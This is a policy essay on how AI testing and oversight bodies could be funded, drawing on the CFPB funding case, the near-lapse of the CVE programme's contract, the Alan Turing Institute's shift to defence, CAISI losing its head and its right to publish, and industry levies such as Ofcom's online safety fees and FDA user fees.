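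A lenders' association argued that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding arrangement violated the Constitution's rule on appropriations. In *CFPB v. Community Financial Services Association of America* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected the argument by seven votes to two. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an appropriation is a law that authorises spending from a specified source of public money for designated purposes. Congress could fund an AI institute in the same way.

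The law that funds the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau through the Federal Reserve stopped protecting it in February 2025. Russell Vought, whom Trump had just made acting director, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter, and the administration then tried to dismiss most of the staff. In July Congress lowered the cap on the bureau's funding from 12% to 6.5%. In November the Justice Department argued that the Federal Reserve could fund the bureau only out of profits and had none. A federal judge rejected that argument in December, and in January 2026 Vought requested $145 million from the Federal Reserve.

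Dodd-Frank removed the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding from Congress's yearly decisions, but it left the bureau's director to decide how much to request. Since *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the president has been able to dismiss the director at will, so in practice the president also controls the request. If the law had required the Federal Reserve to transfer a fixed sum every October without a request, the president could not have used the request to limit the bureau's funding. A hostile director could still have left the money unspent, and a majority in Congress could have changed the formula.

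Presidents can also withhold money that Congress has appropriated in the ordinary way. In August 2025, Trump asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid so late in the fiscal year that the money would expire before Congress had to act. The Supreme Court let the administration keep about $4 billion of it frozen while a lawsuit over the money continued.

### The case for annual votes

A yearly budget vote lets the representatives taxpayers elect correct a body that tests badly or has outlived its purpose. Justice Samuel Alito made a version of this argument in his dissent in the consumer bureau case. In his view, Congress had created an agency that could take public money indefinitely without answering to the people's representatives for it.

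Legislators can also use the annual vote to defend a body against the executive. For fiscal 2026 the administration proposed cutting NIST's research and standards work by $150 million. Congress refused and provided $1.847 billion for the agency, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. When the consumer bureau's own director requested no money, even a sympathetic Congress would have had no annual vote in which to set the bureau's budget.

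Annual bills can also be steadier than large one-off laws. The White House wants to pay for much of its military modernisation through a separate $350 billion budget package. House appropriators object that recurring purchases belong in the annual bills, as MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports. An AI institute given several years' money in such a package would likewise have no line in a regular bill when the money ran out.

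But the argument from democratic control assumes that legislators vote on the body itself, and they usually vote on a much larger bill that includes its funding. CAISI's $10 million for fiscal 2026 was part of a $78 billion bill. The bill passed by 82 votes to 15 in the Senate and 397 to 28 in the House, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Passes FY 2026 Commerce, Justice & Science Appropriations Bill*, but disputes over other things made it more than three months late.

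The deadlock in November 2026, which could force CAISI's staff to stop work after 11 December, also had nothing to do with the quality of their tests. The law firm Steptoe's newsletter, *The Topline* (2026), attributes it to defence totals, the war in Iran and uncertainty over who would lead the Senate Democrats. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reports that a Republican senator warned that a provision on hemp products could "threaten the entire bill".

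Parliament votes each year on the budget of Britain's National Audit Office, which audits government spending. A committee of MPs called the Public Accounts Commission, rather than a minister, examines that budget and presents it to Parliament, so the departments that the office audits do not set its income. This arrangement would suit a technical oversight body that has to test the government's own systems.

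### Dividing the budget between two kinds of law

Legislators can fund different parts of a budget in different ways. Of the invented institute's $25.7 million, $6.1 million pays for model usage and rented chips and $19.6 million for everything else. A statute could make the Treasury pay the $19.6 million automatically every October for five years, adjusted for inflation, and leave the computing money to the annual bill. If the government is the only funder and nobody else could replace its money in time, this reduces the government's leverage from 1 to 0.24. A late budget would then interrupt the expensive tests, but the institute would keep its testers.

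The wording has to close the gaps that weakened CAISI and the consumer bureau. The annual bill should provide "no less than" a stated sum for computing and let the institute carry unspent money into the next year. The five-year payment should not depend on a request from the director, and the statute should require the institute to spend it on the listed duties.

The legislature should vote on renewal at the end of the third year, after an outside review of the institute's methods and the accuracy of its past tests. If the legislature voted against renewal, the institute would have two years to find other money or finish its work. Legislators would also be able to judge the institute on its own, which they can't do when voting on a $78 billion spending bill.

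## What happens when one government pays for everything

Few oversight bodies receive money automatically by law. Most depend on a contract, a grant or a share of a department's budget, often from a single government. In 2025 the American government came within hours of interrupting a software-flaw catalogue that much of the world uses, and British ministers pressed the Alan Turing Institute to change what it works on. In 2026 the White House tightened control of CAISI without cutting its budget.

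### A contract renewed with hours to spare

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly known software flaw its own number, so that security scanners, patch notices and government warnings can all identify it the same way. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, runs the programme and authorises hundreds of companies and agencies to assign the numbers. The money comes from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of the US Department of Homeland Security and is not connected to CAISI.

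On 15 April 2025 someone leaked a letter from Yosry Barsoum, a MITRE vice-president, warning the programme's board that the contract would expire the next day. MITRE told KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that it would add no new entries once the contract expired. About 17 hours after the leak, CISA reversed course, according to CyberScoop's *CVE Foundation eyes year-end launch following 11th-hour rescue of MITRE program*. It extended the contract by 11 months, to 16 March 2026, using an option already written into it, as The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE for 11 months* (2025) shows. CISA did not answer The Record's questions about what would happen when the extension ended.

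CISA denied that money was the problem. Matt Hartman, then its acting head of cybersecurity, blamed a "contract administration issue". Pete Allor, a member of the CVE board, also thought that the negotiations had gone wrong. But several people close to the programme told KrebsOnSecurity that its budget had been left to the last minute before. If Hartman is right, the catalogue came within hours of stopping even though nobody in government wanted to stop it. An administrative failure can do as much damage to a body with one funder as a deliberate cut.

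CISA provided all of the programme's income, a share of 1 in the leverage formula. The programme could replace almost none of that money overnight, and CISA was free to let the contract end, so all of the income was at risk.

No entry was lost, but the scare changed how other organisations behaved. VulnCheck, a security company, reserved blocks of CVE numbers in case the system faltered. A Luxembourg centre promoted a decentralised scheme in which independent bodies issue their own numbers. The EU's cybersecurity agency unveiled its own vulnerability database, although an EU directive had required one since 2022. A catalogue is useful because everyone uses the same one. Ben Edwards, a researcher at the security company Bitsight, told CyberScoop that losing CISA and MITRE would bring "a long period of chaos" as others tried to replace them.

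### The CVE Foundation's case against one sponsor

On 16 April several members of the CVE board announced the CVE Foundation, a non-profit that would take over the programme and find more funders for it. Kent Landfield, one of its officers, said they had registered it the previous summer because they worried about relying on a single funder (Livesay, 2025, *Nonprofit foundation seeks to ensure funding for vulnerability database amid CISA turbulence*). He also said other organisations had asked how they could contribute money.

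The CVE Foundation (2025) argues that dependence on one government threatens both the programme's "sustainability and neutrality". The events of April 2025 are good evidence of the threat to sustainability, but the evidence of a threat to neutrality is thinner and consists mainly of unease among foreign users. A source close to CVE told CSO Online that some Europeans do not want to send technical data about flaws to a programme that the US government pays for (*CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis*, 2026). The source did not describe any case in which CISA had interfered with an entry.

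CVE once had more sponsors. The CVE Program's *CVE Sponsor* page lists a dozen American government bodies that supported it in the past, including NASA, the Treasury, the Air Force and the tax service. A president could have told all of them to stop, since they belonged to one government. But if several agencies contribute, one contracting office's mistake does not have to stop the work. If administrative mistakes are a bigger risk to a programme than political hostility, it can protect itself this way without foreign or private money.

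The Foundation wanted to go much further. Allor, also one of its officers, said dozens of companies and four governments outside the United States had pledged support, and the Foundation could be running by December 2025. He argued that software producers "own this problem" because they create the flaws and fix them. CyberScoop called the Foundation a rival to the existing programme. The Foundation rejected that description in *CVE Funding Model Sparks Debate* (2025), saying it wanted to preserve CVE as the single trusted source.

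Jen Easterly, who ran CISA until January 2025, accused some of the Foundation's founders of a conflict of interest because they had planned to take over the programme while sitting on its board. She also disagreed with Allor about money. She thought the government should pay for CVE, software companies should have a voice, and a balanced group of independent people should govern it. She was proposing to keep the single payer while trying to limit what it controls.

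### A secret contract and a proposed law

The 11 months ended without another crisis. In January, CVE Board members heard that there was "no funding cliff in March", according to the board's minutes (2026). CSO Online reported that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract by then, and sources said CVE had moved to a protected line in CISA's budget. Allor said the programme used to compete for whatever CISA had left over, but that CISA now funds it before dividing up the rest. The Foundation began to reconsider its plans.

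Almost nobody can check how strong this protection is. One board member repeatedly asked to see the contract, but MITRE refused, citing legal protections around its agreement with CISA. A freedom of information request also went unanswered. CSO Online's anonymous source called the agreement "a mystery contract with a mystery number". Even a protected budget line is only an agency's own choice about how to spend the money Congress gives it each year, so a later director could reverse it. Without knowing the contract's end date and termination terms, the board cannot tell how much notice it would get if the funding ended.

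Meanwhile the workload is growing. More than 67,000 new entries had appeared by mid-September 2026, and IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026) cites a forecast of 96,000 for the whole year. CISA published a plan that month to improve the quality of entries but set no deadlines. In *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026), Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck says CISA could already measure many of the results it proposes to track but does not publish the figures. Outsiders therefore do not know what the government pays or how well the programme performs for that money.

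In June 2026 two members of the House proposed putting CVE into law through Amendment 812 to the annual defence bill. Tod Beardsley, a CVE board member who used to work at CISA, writes for his employer, runZero (2026), that the amendment would keep money appropriated for CVE available until spent and let the programme accept voluntary contributions from abroad. Both changes would have helped in April 2025.

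The same amendment would give the payer much more control. CISA would become the programme's operating authority, a role MITRE fills in practice today. CISA's director would appoint every rotating member of a new board of up to 15 people, after considering recommendations from Congress, industry and others. The director could remove members only for reasons such as neglect of duty, and at least five of the first appointees would have to come from the existing board. Beardsley likes the idea of a board that can order improvements, though he expects he might lose his own seat. But he worries that foreign users will build their own systems if CVE becomes an explicit function of the US government.

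The House never voted on Amendment 812, which stalled on 30 June when the House rejected the procedural rule for debating the whole defence bill. In August CISA officials warned Congress against rules that would make the programme slower to adapt, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*. The CVE board had been similarly uncomfortable with an earlier draft in January, and members said that, as far as they knew, nobody had consulted the people who run the programme.

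CISA has an obvious interest in keeping its discretion, but the warning has some merit. The amendment calls for a ten-year modernisation plan, and Beardsley points out that the programme's urgent problems, such as a flood of reports from AI tools, can't wait that long. To secure the funding without this problem, Congress could set the payment and the notice period in law and leave technical rules, such as how the programme formats its entries, to the board.

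### The Alan Turing Institute changes course

The Alan Turing Institute is Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Five universities and a public research council founded it as a charity in 2015. It mostly does research, which has included work on AI ethics and online safety, and does not test companies' models for the state. In 2024 the research council awarded it £100 million over five years. The government was its main funder, but the institute also has income from universities, companies and charities.

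In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told the institute's chair, Doug Gurr, in a letter that defence and national security should become the core of its work. He suggested that it needed executives with a suitable background, and said the government could review its longer-term funding the following year. Gurr agreed to put defence first. The institute would continue some work on health and the environment where it fitted the government's aims and other funders were interested.

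In August a group of staff complained about the institute's leadership and spending to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. They warned that the institute could collapse if the government withdrew the grant. Jean Innes, the chief executive, announced in September that she would step down. In October the institute set out a new programme on defence and national security and brought in a former senior air force officer to advise on it. By the end of 2025 the government had not withdrawn any of the £100 million.

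Kyle could not choose the chief executive or direct the research, because those decisions belong to the charity's trustees. But he could influence the next grant, and a letter that mentioned it was enough to change the institute's stated priorities within months. This is the clearest example here of a funder gaining influence through funding alone.

Some of the later changes would probably have happened without the letter. The institute had already begun to close projects and cut jobs, and in December 2024 more than 90 staff had signed a letter of no confidence in its leaders. A weak institute is also easier to redirect, because trustees facing a staff revolt are less able to refuse a minister.

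### CAISI keeps its budget and loses its voice

In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as head of CAISI four days after he started. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department deleted, without explanation, a section of its website about CAISI's agreements to test models from xAI, Google and Microsoft. The ban on publishing model assessments followed in June.

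CAISI kept its budget throughout, and its staff continued testing models, according to two of Transformer's sources. They appear to have tested an Anthropic model only days before the government used export controls to block the company's Mythos and Fable models. Transformer concludes that the results had little effect on that decision, which resulted from a contest between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The article relies partly on unnamed sources and openly argues for a stronger CAISI, but Burns's removal and the end of publication do not depend on how one interprets the politics.

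Funding explains very little of this. Officials could appoint CAISI's head, dismiss him and instruct his successor, so they did not need to threaten its budget. Even if Congress had given CAISI $100 million under a ten-year guarantee, the White House could have removed Burns just as quickly.

CISA's position in the CVE programme is almost the reverse. It has 3 of the 24 seats on the board and cannot appoint the other members, yet Beardsley thinks it has outsized influence because it pays for everything. Anyone assessing a public body should therefore ask separately who can stop its funding and who can dismiss its director. A reform that deals with one power can leave the other unchanged or even increase it, as Amendment 812 would.

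### Whether a second payer would have helped

A second funder, even a small one, would almost certainly have prevented the CVE emergency. KrebsOnSecurity puts the award to MITRE at about $40 million for the previous year, or $3.3 million a month. The Record gives $57.8 million for the contract, perhaps because federal records list both the money committed so far and the maximum with all options. Barsoum's letter indicates that the contract also covered several related programmes, so CVE alone should cost less than either figure implies. Based on the $40 million figure, a partner could have funded another month to sort out the paperwork by advancing 8% of a year's cost.

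The money would also have needed a legal route to MITRE, which runs CVE through a federally sponsored research centre, because federal rules restrict the outside work such centres can take on. Offers of help made on the last evening of a contract are of little use if nobody has agreed beforehand who may accept them.

A second funder would have partly helped the Turing Institute. Kyle's letter mattered because no other funder was ready to replace £20 million a year. Gurr's answer suggests that outside money could keep some health and environmental research going, at least where ministers did not object. With a second core funder, the trustees could have refused to give up those subjects and accepted a smaller budget. A funder that pays only for named projects would have given them less freedom to refuse, because it does not cover salaries and buildings.

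In CAISI's case, a foundation that paid half the costs would still have had no vote on Burns's removal. It could have made publication a condition of its grant and withdrawn the money when the administration broke that condition, but CAISI would then have had half its funding and still no permission to publish. A federal office also generally needs authority from Congress to keep and spend outside money.

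A second institution would have done more for the public than a second funder. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute have an agreement to share research and testing, and the White House cannot order the British institute to stay silent. Transformer notes that OpenAI and Anthropic credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities, and CAISI with none, in the documents they published with recent models. Having a second institution works for testing, where two laboratories can examine the same model and check each other's work, but it works badly for a catalogue like CVE, because two competing lists of numbers undermine the purpose of having a list.

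### The case for one accountable payer

In *The Mandate, Mission, and Momentum to lead the CVE Program*, Nick Andersen argues on CISA's behalf that government should lead the program. He says CISA answers to the American people for protecting critical infrastructure, while private organisations face conflicts of interest and put shareholders ahead of national security. The CVE Foundation is a non-profit with no shareholders, but the objection does apply to the software companies that would help to fund it. The catalogue lists flaws in their products, and a company might prefer that some entries appear late or sound less serious.

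A broader argument appeals to democracy. Taxpayers fund public research, and the ministers they elect may decide that defence needs it more than housing or health. On this view Kyle was doing his job, and an institute that takes £100 million of public money but won't let anyone challenge its preferences has a weaker claim than he does to set its priorities. Even Burns's removal has a possible defence. A government may reasonably hesitate to put a company's former researcher in charge of testing that company and its rivals, though hostility to one company is a much worse reason for the removal.

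This argument justifies government control over what an institute studies better than control over what it publishes. When a minister says publicly that an institute should study defence, voters can judge the choice and other funders can pick up the work it drops. But if officials let the tests continue and stop the reports, the public pays for evidence it cannot use to judge anyone, including the government. A government may have good reason to withhold details that would help an attacker, but it can usually publish a summary without them.

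Having a single funder is also cheaper and simpler. Each additional funder wants its own agreement, meetings and accounts, and each can wait for the others to pay first. The extra cost is modest for a sizeable body, though. If each additional funder took up half of one administrator's time at the invented institute, five more funders would add about $540,000 a year in salary, benefits and overhead, or 2% of the institute's $25.7 million budget.

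The more serious drawback of having several funders is that responsibility becomes less clear. When a body with one funder fails, everyone, including the funder, knows who is to blame. CISA renewed the CVE contract within a day of the leak, probably partly because everyone could see that the renewal depended on it. With ten sponsors, a slow decline might have gone on for years without any of them feeling responsible for stopping it. Having several funders also gives little security if one pays far more than the rest, as the US withdrawal from the World Health Organization showed.

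Relying on one government payer is therefore easiest to justify when the body's work must stay unified, the contract is public and long, and someone other than the payer controls publication. CVE meets the first condition but not the second. CAISI's payer and budget were known, but the government that funded it also controlled what it could publish.

### Warning signs in documents

Problems caused by depending on one government for money often show up in contracts, letters and minutes before they affect the work, though each sign can also have a harmless explanation.

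| Sign | Where to look | Example | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short extension | Contract and grant records | CVE's 11 months from April 2025 | The contract always had an option of that length |
| Late renewal | The gap between the signature and the expiry date | CISA acted on CVE only hours before the contract ended | The payer habitually signs late but always pays |
| Secret terms | Requests and refusals in board minutes | MITRE would not show its new contract to the CVE board | The contract contains commercial or security details |
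| Changed remit letter | Ministers' letters and grant conditions | Kyle's letter to the Turing Institute in July 2025 | A government has new priorities and announces them openly |
| Withheld reports | Lists of tests compared with published results; archived web pages | CAISI's assessments after June 2026 | Some findings would help attackers |

One late signature usually means an overworked contracting office, but several problems in a row are more serious. At CAISI, the removal of the head, the deletion of the testing agreements and the end of publication came in consecutive months, and a reader who checked the website in May had some warning of what happened in June. A remit letter is more worrying when it mentions the next grant, as Kyle's did, because the trustees can see that refusing might lose them the money.

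A funding renewal comes too late if it leaves less time than the staff's notice period. If testers are entitled to three months' notice and the renewal arrives two months before the money ends, it is a month late. The director has already had to either warn staff that they may lose their jobs or promise salaries that the body may be unable to pay. Good testers can find other work quickly, and some will leave after the first such warning even if the money arrives. The board can ask the government to put a decision date in the funding contract, at least one notice period before the money ends, and can publish that date so that outsiders notice if the government misses it.

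## Charging the industry through levies and fees

When governments renew funding late or attach conditions to it, a law can make the industry pay instead. Britain's technology secretary gave the usual justification in *Implementation of the Online Safety Act* (Kendall, 2025), saying that companies earning revenue from online services should cover the cost of regulating them. The drafters of such a law must decide which companies pay, how to measure their size, how to calculate a bill from that measure, whether to cap the bill, who sets the total, who collects it and what happens to a surplus. Existing schemes differ on most of these points.

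| Scheme | Who pays | Basis of the charge | Limit on one payer | Who sets the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom's online safety fees (UK) | Online services with at least £250m of relevant revenue | Relevant worldwide revenue | None | Ofcom, up to its costs |
| Digital Services Act fees (EU) | Platforms and search engines with at least 45m monthly users in the EU | Users in the EU | 0.05% of worldwide profit | European Commission, from its estimated costs |
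| Audit regulator's support fee (US) | Mostly listed companies | Stock-market value | None | The regulator's board, with another agency's approval |
| Drug user fees (US) | Drug companies | A price per application and per approved product | Fixed prices | Congress, after the drug regulator negotiates with industry |
| Chemical registration fees (EU) | Companies that register chemicals | Tonnage and company size | Fixed prices | Nobody directly: income depends on how many companies register |

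### Who is liable and how to measure their size

A revenue threshold spares small firms and saves the regulator from sending thousands of small invoices. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, charges a provider only if its "qualifying worldwide revenue" reaches £250 million a year, according to Ofcom's *Online safety fees* (2025). It also exempts providers that earn less than £10 million from British users, because it thought charging them as if they had a large British presence would be disproportionate, according to CMS's *Online Safety Act*. Just over 40 providers reported that they might have to pay in the first year.

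Revenue is a convenient measure because companies already publish audited accounts, and companies with more revenue can afford to pay more. But many AI developers belong to groups that earn most of their money outside AI. Ofcom faced the same problem with companies that run both regulated and unregulated services. It counts only revenue that arises from the relevant parts of a regulated service, and asks companies to divide mixed revenue on a "just and reasonable basis". Some income from an unregulated service can also count, if the company would not have earned it without the regulated one. An AI levy would need a similar rule for a search engine whose advertising depends on the company's own model.

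Basing the levy on the number of users avoids disputes about revenue, but users are hard to count. One person may use several devices, and nobody can count the users of a model that anyone may download and run privately. A charge per user also falls heavily on free services.

Computing power is closer to what a tester worries about, since the models trained with the most computing are usually among the most capable. It works better for deciding who should pay a levy than for setting the amount. If the amount depended on computing power, the regulator would have to rely on developers' own records of their training runs, and a discovery that let developers train models with less computing would reduce its income even if those models were just as dangerous.

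New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, combines two of these measures. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. As amended in 2026, the act appears to let the state's Department of Financial Services charge those developers for the cost of the office that oversees them. The department already recovers its costs from the banks and insurers it supervises, but it can divide them among many firms. Very few AI developers meet both of the act's tests.

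### A worked levy for five developers

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a body costs $100 million a year and five developers with combined revenue of $170 billion must pay for it. The simplest formula charges everyone the same percentage:

*rate = total cost ÷ total revenue = $100 million ÷ $170 billion ≈ 0.059%*

Each firm's bill is this rate times its revenue. The two largest firms pay 79% of the total, so the legislature might cap any one firm's share at 25%.

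| Developer | Revenue ($bn) | Bill at a single rate ($m) | Bill with a 25% cap ($m) | Rate with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 41.2 | 25.0 | 0.036% |
| B | 65 | 38.2 | 25.0 | 0.038% |
| C | 20 | 11.8 | 25.0 | 0.125% |
| D | 10 | 5.9 | 16.7 | 0.167% |
| E | 5 | 2.9 | 8.3 | 0.167% |

The cap has to work in stages. Once A and B pay $25 million each, the other three must pay the remaining $50 million. In proportion to revenue, C would owe $28.6 million of this, also above the cap. C therefore pays $25 million, and D and E split the last $25 million two to one. The smallest firm pays more than four times the largest firm's rate.

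A levy can therefore leave the body as dependent on a few payers as donations would. When a few firms earn most of the revenue, a formula can't both be proportional and spread the cost evenly. The legislature could reduce this conflict by capping A and B at $25 million and leaving the other three firms at the single rate, but the government would then have to cover the $29.4 million shortfall and would become the largest payer.

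A levy could also charge companies outside the industry under examination. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit American companies, gets most of its money from publicly traded companies. Thousands of them contribute, so no single company's share matters much. An AI levy could similarly charge large businesses that buy AI services, although the regulator would first have to find them and measure what they buy.

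Relying heavily on one payer is less dangerous under a levy than under voluntary funding. No firm may lawfully withhold a compulsory levy, so *d* in the leverage formula is zero. If developer A left the market, the other four would pay 0.1% of their revenue under the next year's formula, which would again raise the full $100 million. A could still leave the body $41.2 million short for part of a year by paying late. It could also lobby for a smaller body or challenge the levy in court.

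Some critics of the current arrangements might not accept even a compulsory levy. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, ask whether those who check an AI laboratory are "neither paid by the organisation nor answerable to it". Read literally, that test rules out a body that gets 41% of its money from one developer. But company funding is objectionable mostly because the company can stop paying or take its business elsewhere, and a levy allows neither. Whoever can change the levy formula has more power over the body than the firms that pay the levy.

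### What happens when the largest payers sue

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has challenged both the British and the European charges in court. In October 2026 it asked the High Court in London to limit how Ofcom calculates fees and maximum fines. Its barrister, Monica Carss-Frisk, argued that Ofcom's approach makes a handful of companies bear most of the cost of a law that covers a wide range of services (News, *Meta challenges UK media regulator over fees, fines*, 2026). Ofcom replied that it had "struck a careful balance" (Stanciuc, *Meta challenges Ofcom's online safety fine maths in UK court*, 2026).

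Carss-Frisk's complaint about concentration is plausible, because Ofcom charges every provider the same percentage of its qualifying revenue. A company with £100 billion pays 400 times as much as one with £250 million. Ofcom had indicated a rate of 0.02% to 0.03% for planning purposes, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom closes initial online safety fees notification window*. At that rate, the larger company would owe £20 million to £30 million and the smaller £50,000 to £75,000.

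Meta wants charges to reflect regulated services in the countries where they operate, but this would not necessarily spread the cost. If Ofcom counted only British revenue, it would still have to recover the same total, so the rate would rise. For example, if every payer earned a tenth of its revenue in Britain, the rate would rise tenfold and nobody's bill would change. Meta would pay less only if it earned a smaller share of its revenue in Britain than the other payers did.

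Ofcom uses the same definition of qualifying worldwide revenue to set its fees and to cap its fines, which can reach 10% of that revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. For a company with £100 billion of worldwide revenue, including £5 billion in Britain, counting only British revenue would cut the maximum fine from £10 billion to £500 million. Because the fine is the larger sum at stake, a company has good reason to challenge the definition even if it accepts the fee. Drafters can protect a levy from such challenges by defining revenue separately for the levy and for penalties.

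The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* reported on 30 October that the ruling on fees was still to come. That day, the same court rejected a separate challenge by Meta, TikTok and X to Ofcom's demands for data. Ofcom had opened a formal investigation of Meta earlier that month, so it was investigating one of its largest payers while Meta was contesting the basis of Ofcom's funding.

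Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission supervises very large online platforms and charges them in proportion to their average monthly users in the EU. To make the user counts comparable, it used data from outside companies and described its method in an annex to each platform's bill. On 10 September 2025, the EU's General Court annulled the 2023 bills for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok on procedural grounds. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025), the court held that the method was an essential part of the fee and therefore should have been set out in a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block.

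The companies did not get their money back. The court found no error in the obligation to pay, so it kept the old bills in effect while the Commission put the method into a delegated act and issued new decisions. It allowed at most 12 months for this after the judgments became final, a period that ended around 20 November 2026 if nobody appealed. The Commission called the change a formal correction, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025). Under the ruling, the Commission could keep counting users in much the same way, provided it set out the method in a delegated act.

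Meta expected a fee of €11 million for 2024, or roughly 0.03% of its 2023 profit of $39 billion. Companies will evidently litigate even over charges this small, so a new body should expect legal challenges. Its statute can require firms to pay first and claim refunds later, and the whole fee calculation can be set out in legislation before the body sends its first invoice.

The EU caps each provider's fee at 0.05% of its worldwide profit, so a platform that makes a loss pays nothing, however many users it has. Meta and TikTok argued that this unfairly burdened profitable firms, according to Catenaa's *Meta, TikTok win EU court fight over tech fees* (2025). The Commission still has to recover its costs, so profitable platforms pay more when others are exempt. A profit-based cap would suit AI testing badly, because a developer that makes a loss by training ever larger models would pay nothing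 for testing them. The EU AI Act has no comparable fee.

### Who sets the total

A body that sets its own budget and can make others pay for it has little reason to economise. British law requires Ofcom's total fees to meet, but not exceed, the annual cost of its online safety work. The *Guidance to the regulator about fees relating to the Online Safety Act* describes the scheme as cost neutral for the exchequer. The rule prevents Ofcom from profiting from the fees, but it does not stop its costs from growing. After each year Ofcom must publish what it received, what firms still owe and what the work cost.

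The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has a stronger outside check. Congress created it in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, and gave it the power to charge a levy without an annual appropriation. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, must approve its budget and the levy each year. Neither the listed companies that pay the levy nor the audit firms the PCAOB inspects have a vote. Congress also required the PCAOB to spend the fines it collects on scholarships for accounting students, so it cannot increase its budget by punishing more firms.

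The SEC must approve the PCAOB's budget, which gives it the control over funding that the levy took away from Congress. It approved a 2026 budget of about $362 million, 9% less than the year before. The SEC also appoints the board's members, and in 2025 it forced out the chair. That year the House voted to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC, but the provision did not survive in the Senate. The levy's formula could not have prevented the budget cut, the chair's removal or the House vote.

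Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create an "auditor of auditors" for AI on the PCAOB's model, with government approval of its standards. If the body were also funded like the PCAOB, the drafters would have to decide how much discretion over its budget to give the approving agency. A statute could let the agency reject an increase but require the legislature's consent for any cut of more than, say, 5% from the previous year. The agency could then stop the body from growing at the industry's expense but could not use the budget to punish an unwelcome finding.

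### Collection, surpluses and the first invoice

A levy takes years to start. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, but the regulations defining qualifying revenue followed only in September 2025, and the £250 million threshold took effect that December. Ofcom's *Statement of Charging Principles* (2025) explains that Ofcom could not lawfully charge anyone until it had a statement of principles. Ofcom published the final version in March 2026 and sent the first invoices that October, three years after the act and halfway through the financial year they covered.

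A new body therefore needs other money for its first two or three years, and working capital after that. If the $100 million body in the example started work in April and sent its invoices in October, it would need $50 million to operate until then. Ofcom plans to start sending its invoices in April each year from 2027. The Online Safety Act lets Ofcom recover the cost of preparing the regime over several years from the firms that pay fees. A government could similarly lend an AI institute its start-up money and have the industry repay it.

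Collecting the money takes more work than one would expect from the formula. Several providers did not give Ofcom the evidence it had recommended, and it used its legal powers to demand more from some of them. Ofcom cannot calculate any provider's final bill until it has checked every provider's revenue, because the rate depends on the total. If one large firm understates its revenue by half, all the others pay more. To make companies pay on time, the PCAOB bars auditors from signing a clean opinion on a company's accounts while the company's share of the levy is overdue. A listed company can hardly do without a clean opinion.

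Ofcom must carry any surplus or deficit forward and take it into account when setting the next year's fees. This is fair to the payers, but it prevents the regulator from building up savings. If legislators want the new body to hold a reserve, the statute has to count contributions to the reserve as a permitted cost.

### When income depends on transactions

The European Chemicals Agency shows the risk of relying on one-time fees. EU law set deadlines in 2010, 2013 and 2018 for companies to register the chemicals they made or imported, and required them to pay a fee for each registration. In 2010 the agency collected about €350 million, several times what it spent, and the surplus let it operate without an EU subsidy for the next few years. Its fee income fell sharply after the 2018 deadline, but it still had to check existing registrations and assess which chemicals were dangerous, so the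 EU budget had to pay for more of this work.

The agency also gave large discounts to small companies, which declared their own size. It later had to check those declarations and found that many companies had claimed discounts they were not entitled to. These checks took staff away from work on chemicals.

An AI institute that charged for each evaluation would be vulnerable in the same way. If the invented institute charged its average cost of $1.43 million per evaluation and developers submitted enough models for only 12 evaluations instead of 18, it would lose $8.6 million of income. It would save at most $3.5 million, or $590,000 per cancelled evaluation, because it would still have to pay for its test builders, lawyers and premises. The shortfall would be at least $5 million.

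The institute could avoid most of this by charging $590,000 for each evaluation, which would raise $10.6 million in a normal year, and recovering the other $15.1 million of its budget through a levy. A drop in submissions would then reduce income and costs by similar amounts. Developers would still have a reason to describe a new model as a minor update to avoid the fee, so the law would have to define which changes require a test.

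### How American drug companies pay their regulator

The most closely studied industry fees are those that drug companies pay the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a medicine can be sold. In the 1980s the FDA often took more than two years to decide on a new drug. Companies had long opposed fees because they feared that Congress would cut the FDA's budget by the same amount, leaving decisions as slow as before. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 addressed this concern by adding the fees to public money and linking them to faster decisions.

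Two main conditions keep industry fees from replacing the FDA's public funding. The FDA may collect the fees only if Congress keeps the agency's ordinary appropriation above a historical level, adjusted for inflation. It may spend them only if it also spends a minimum amount of public money on drug review. If Congress cut public funding far enough, the FDA would lose the fees as well.

As a side effect, the rule drew money away from the FDA's other programmes. The agency had to keep up its public spending on drug review even when Congress did not raise its appropriation enough to cover pay rises. For the first ten years, it also could not use the fees to monitor drugs already on sale. Congress loosened that restriction in 2002 and removed it in 2007, after the withdrawal of the painkiller Vioxx had drawn attention to risks that emerge after approval. An AI levy that paid only for tests before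 release would leave the same gap in monitoring after release.

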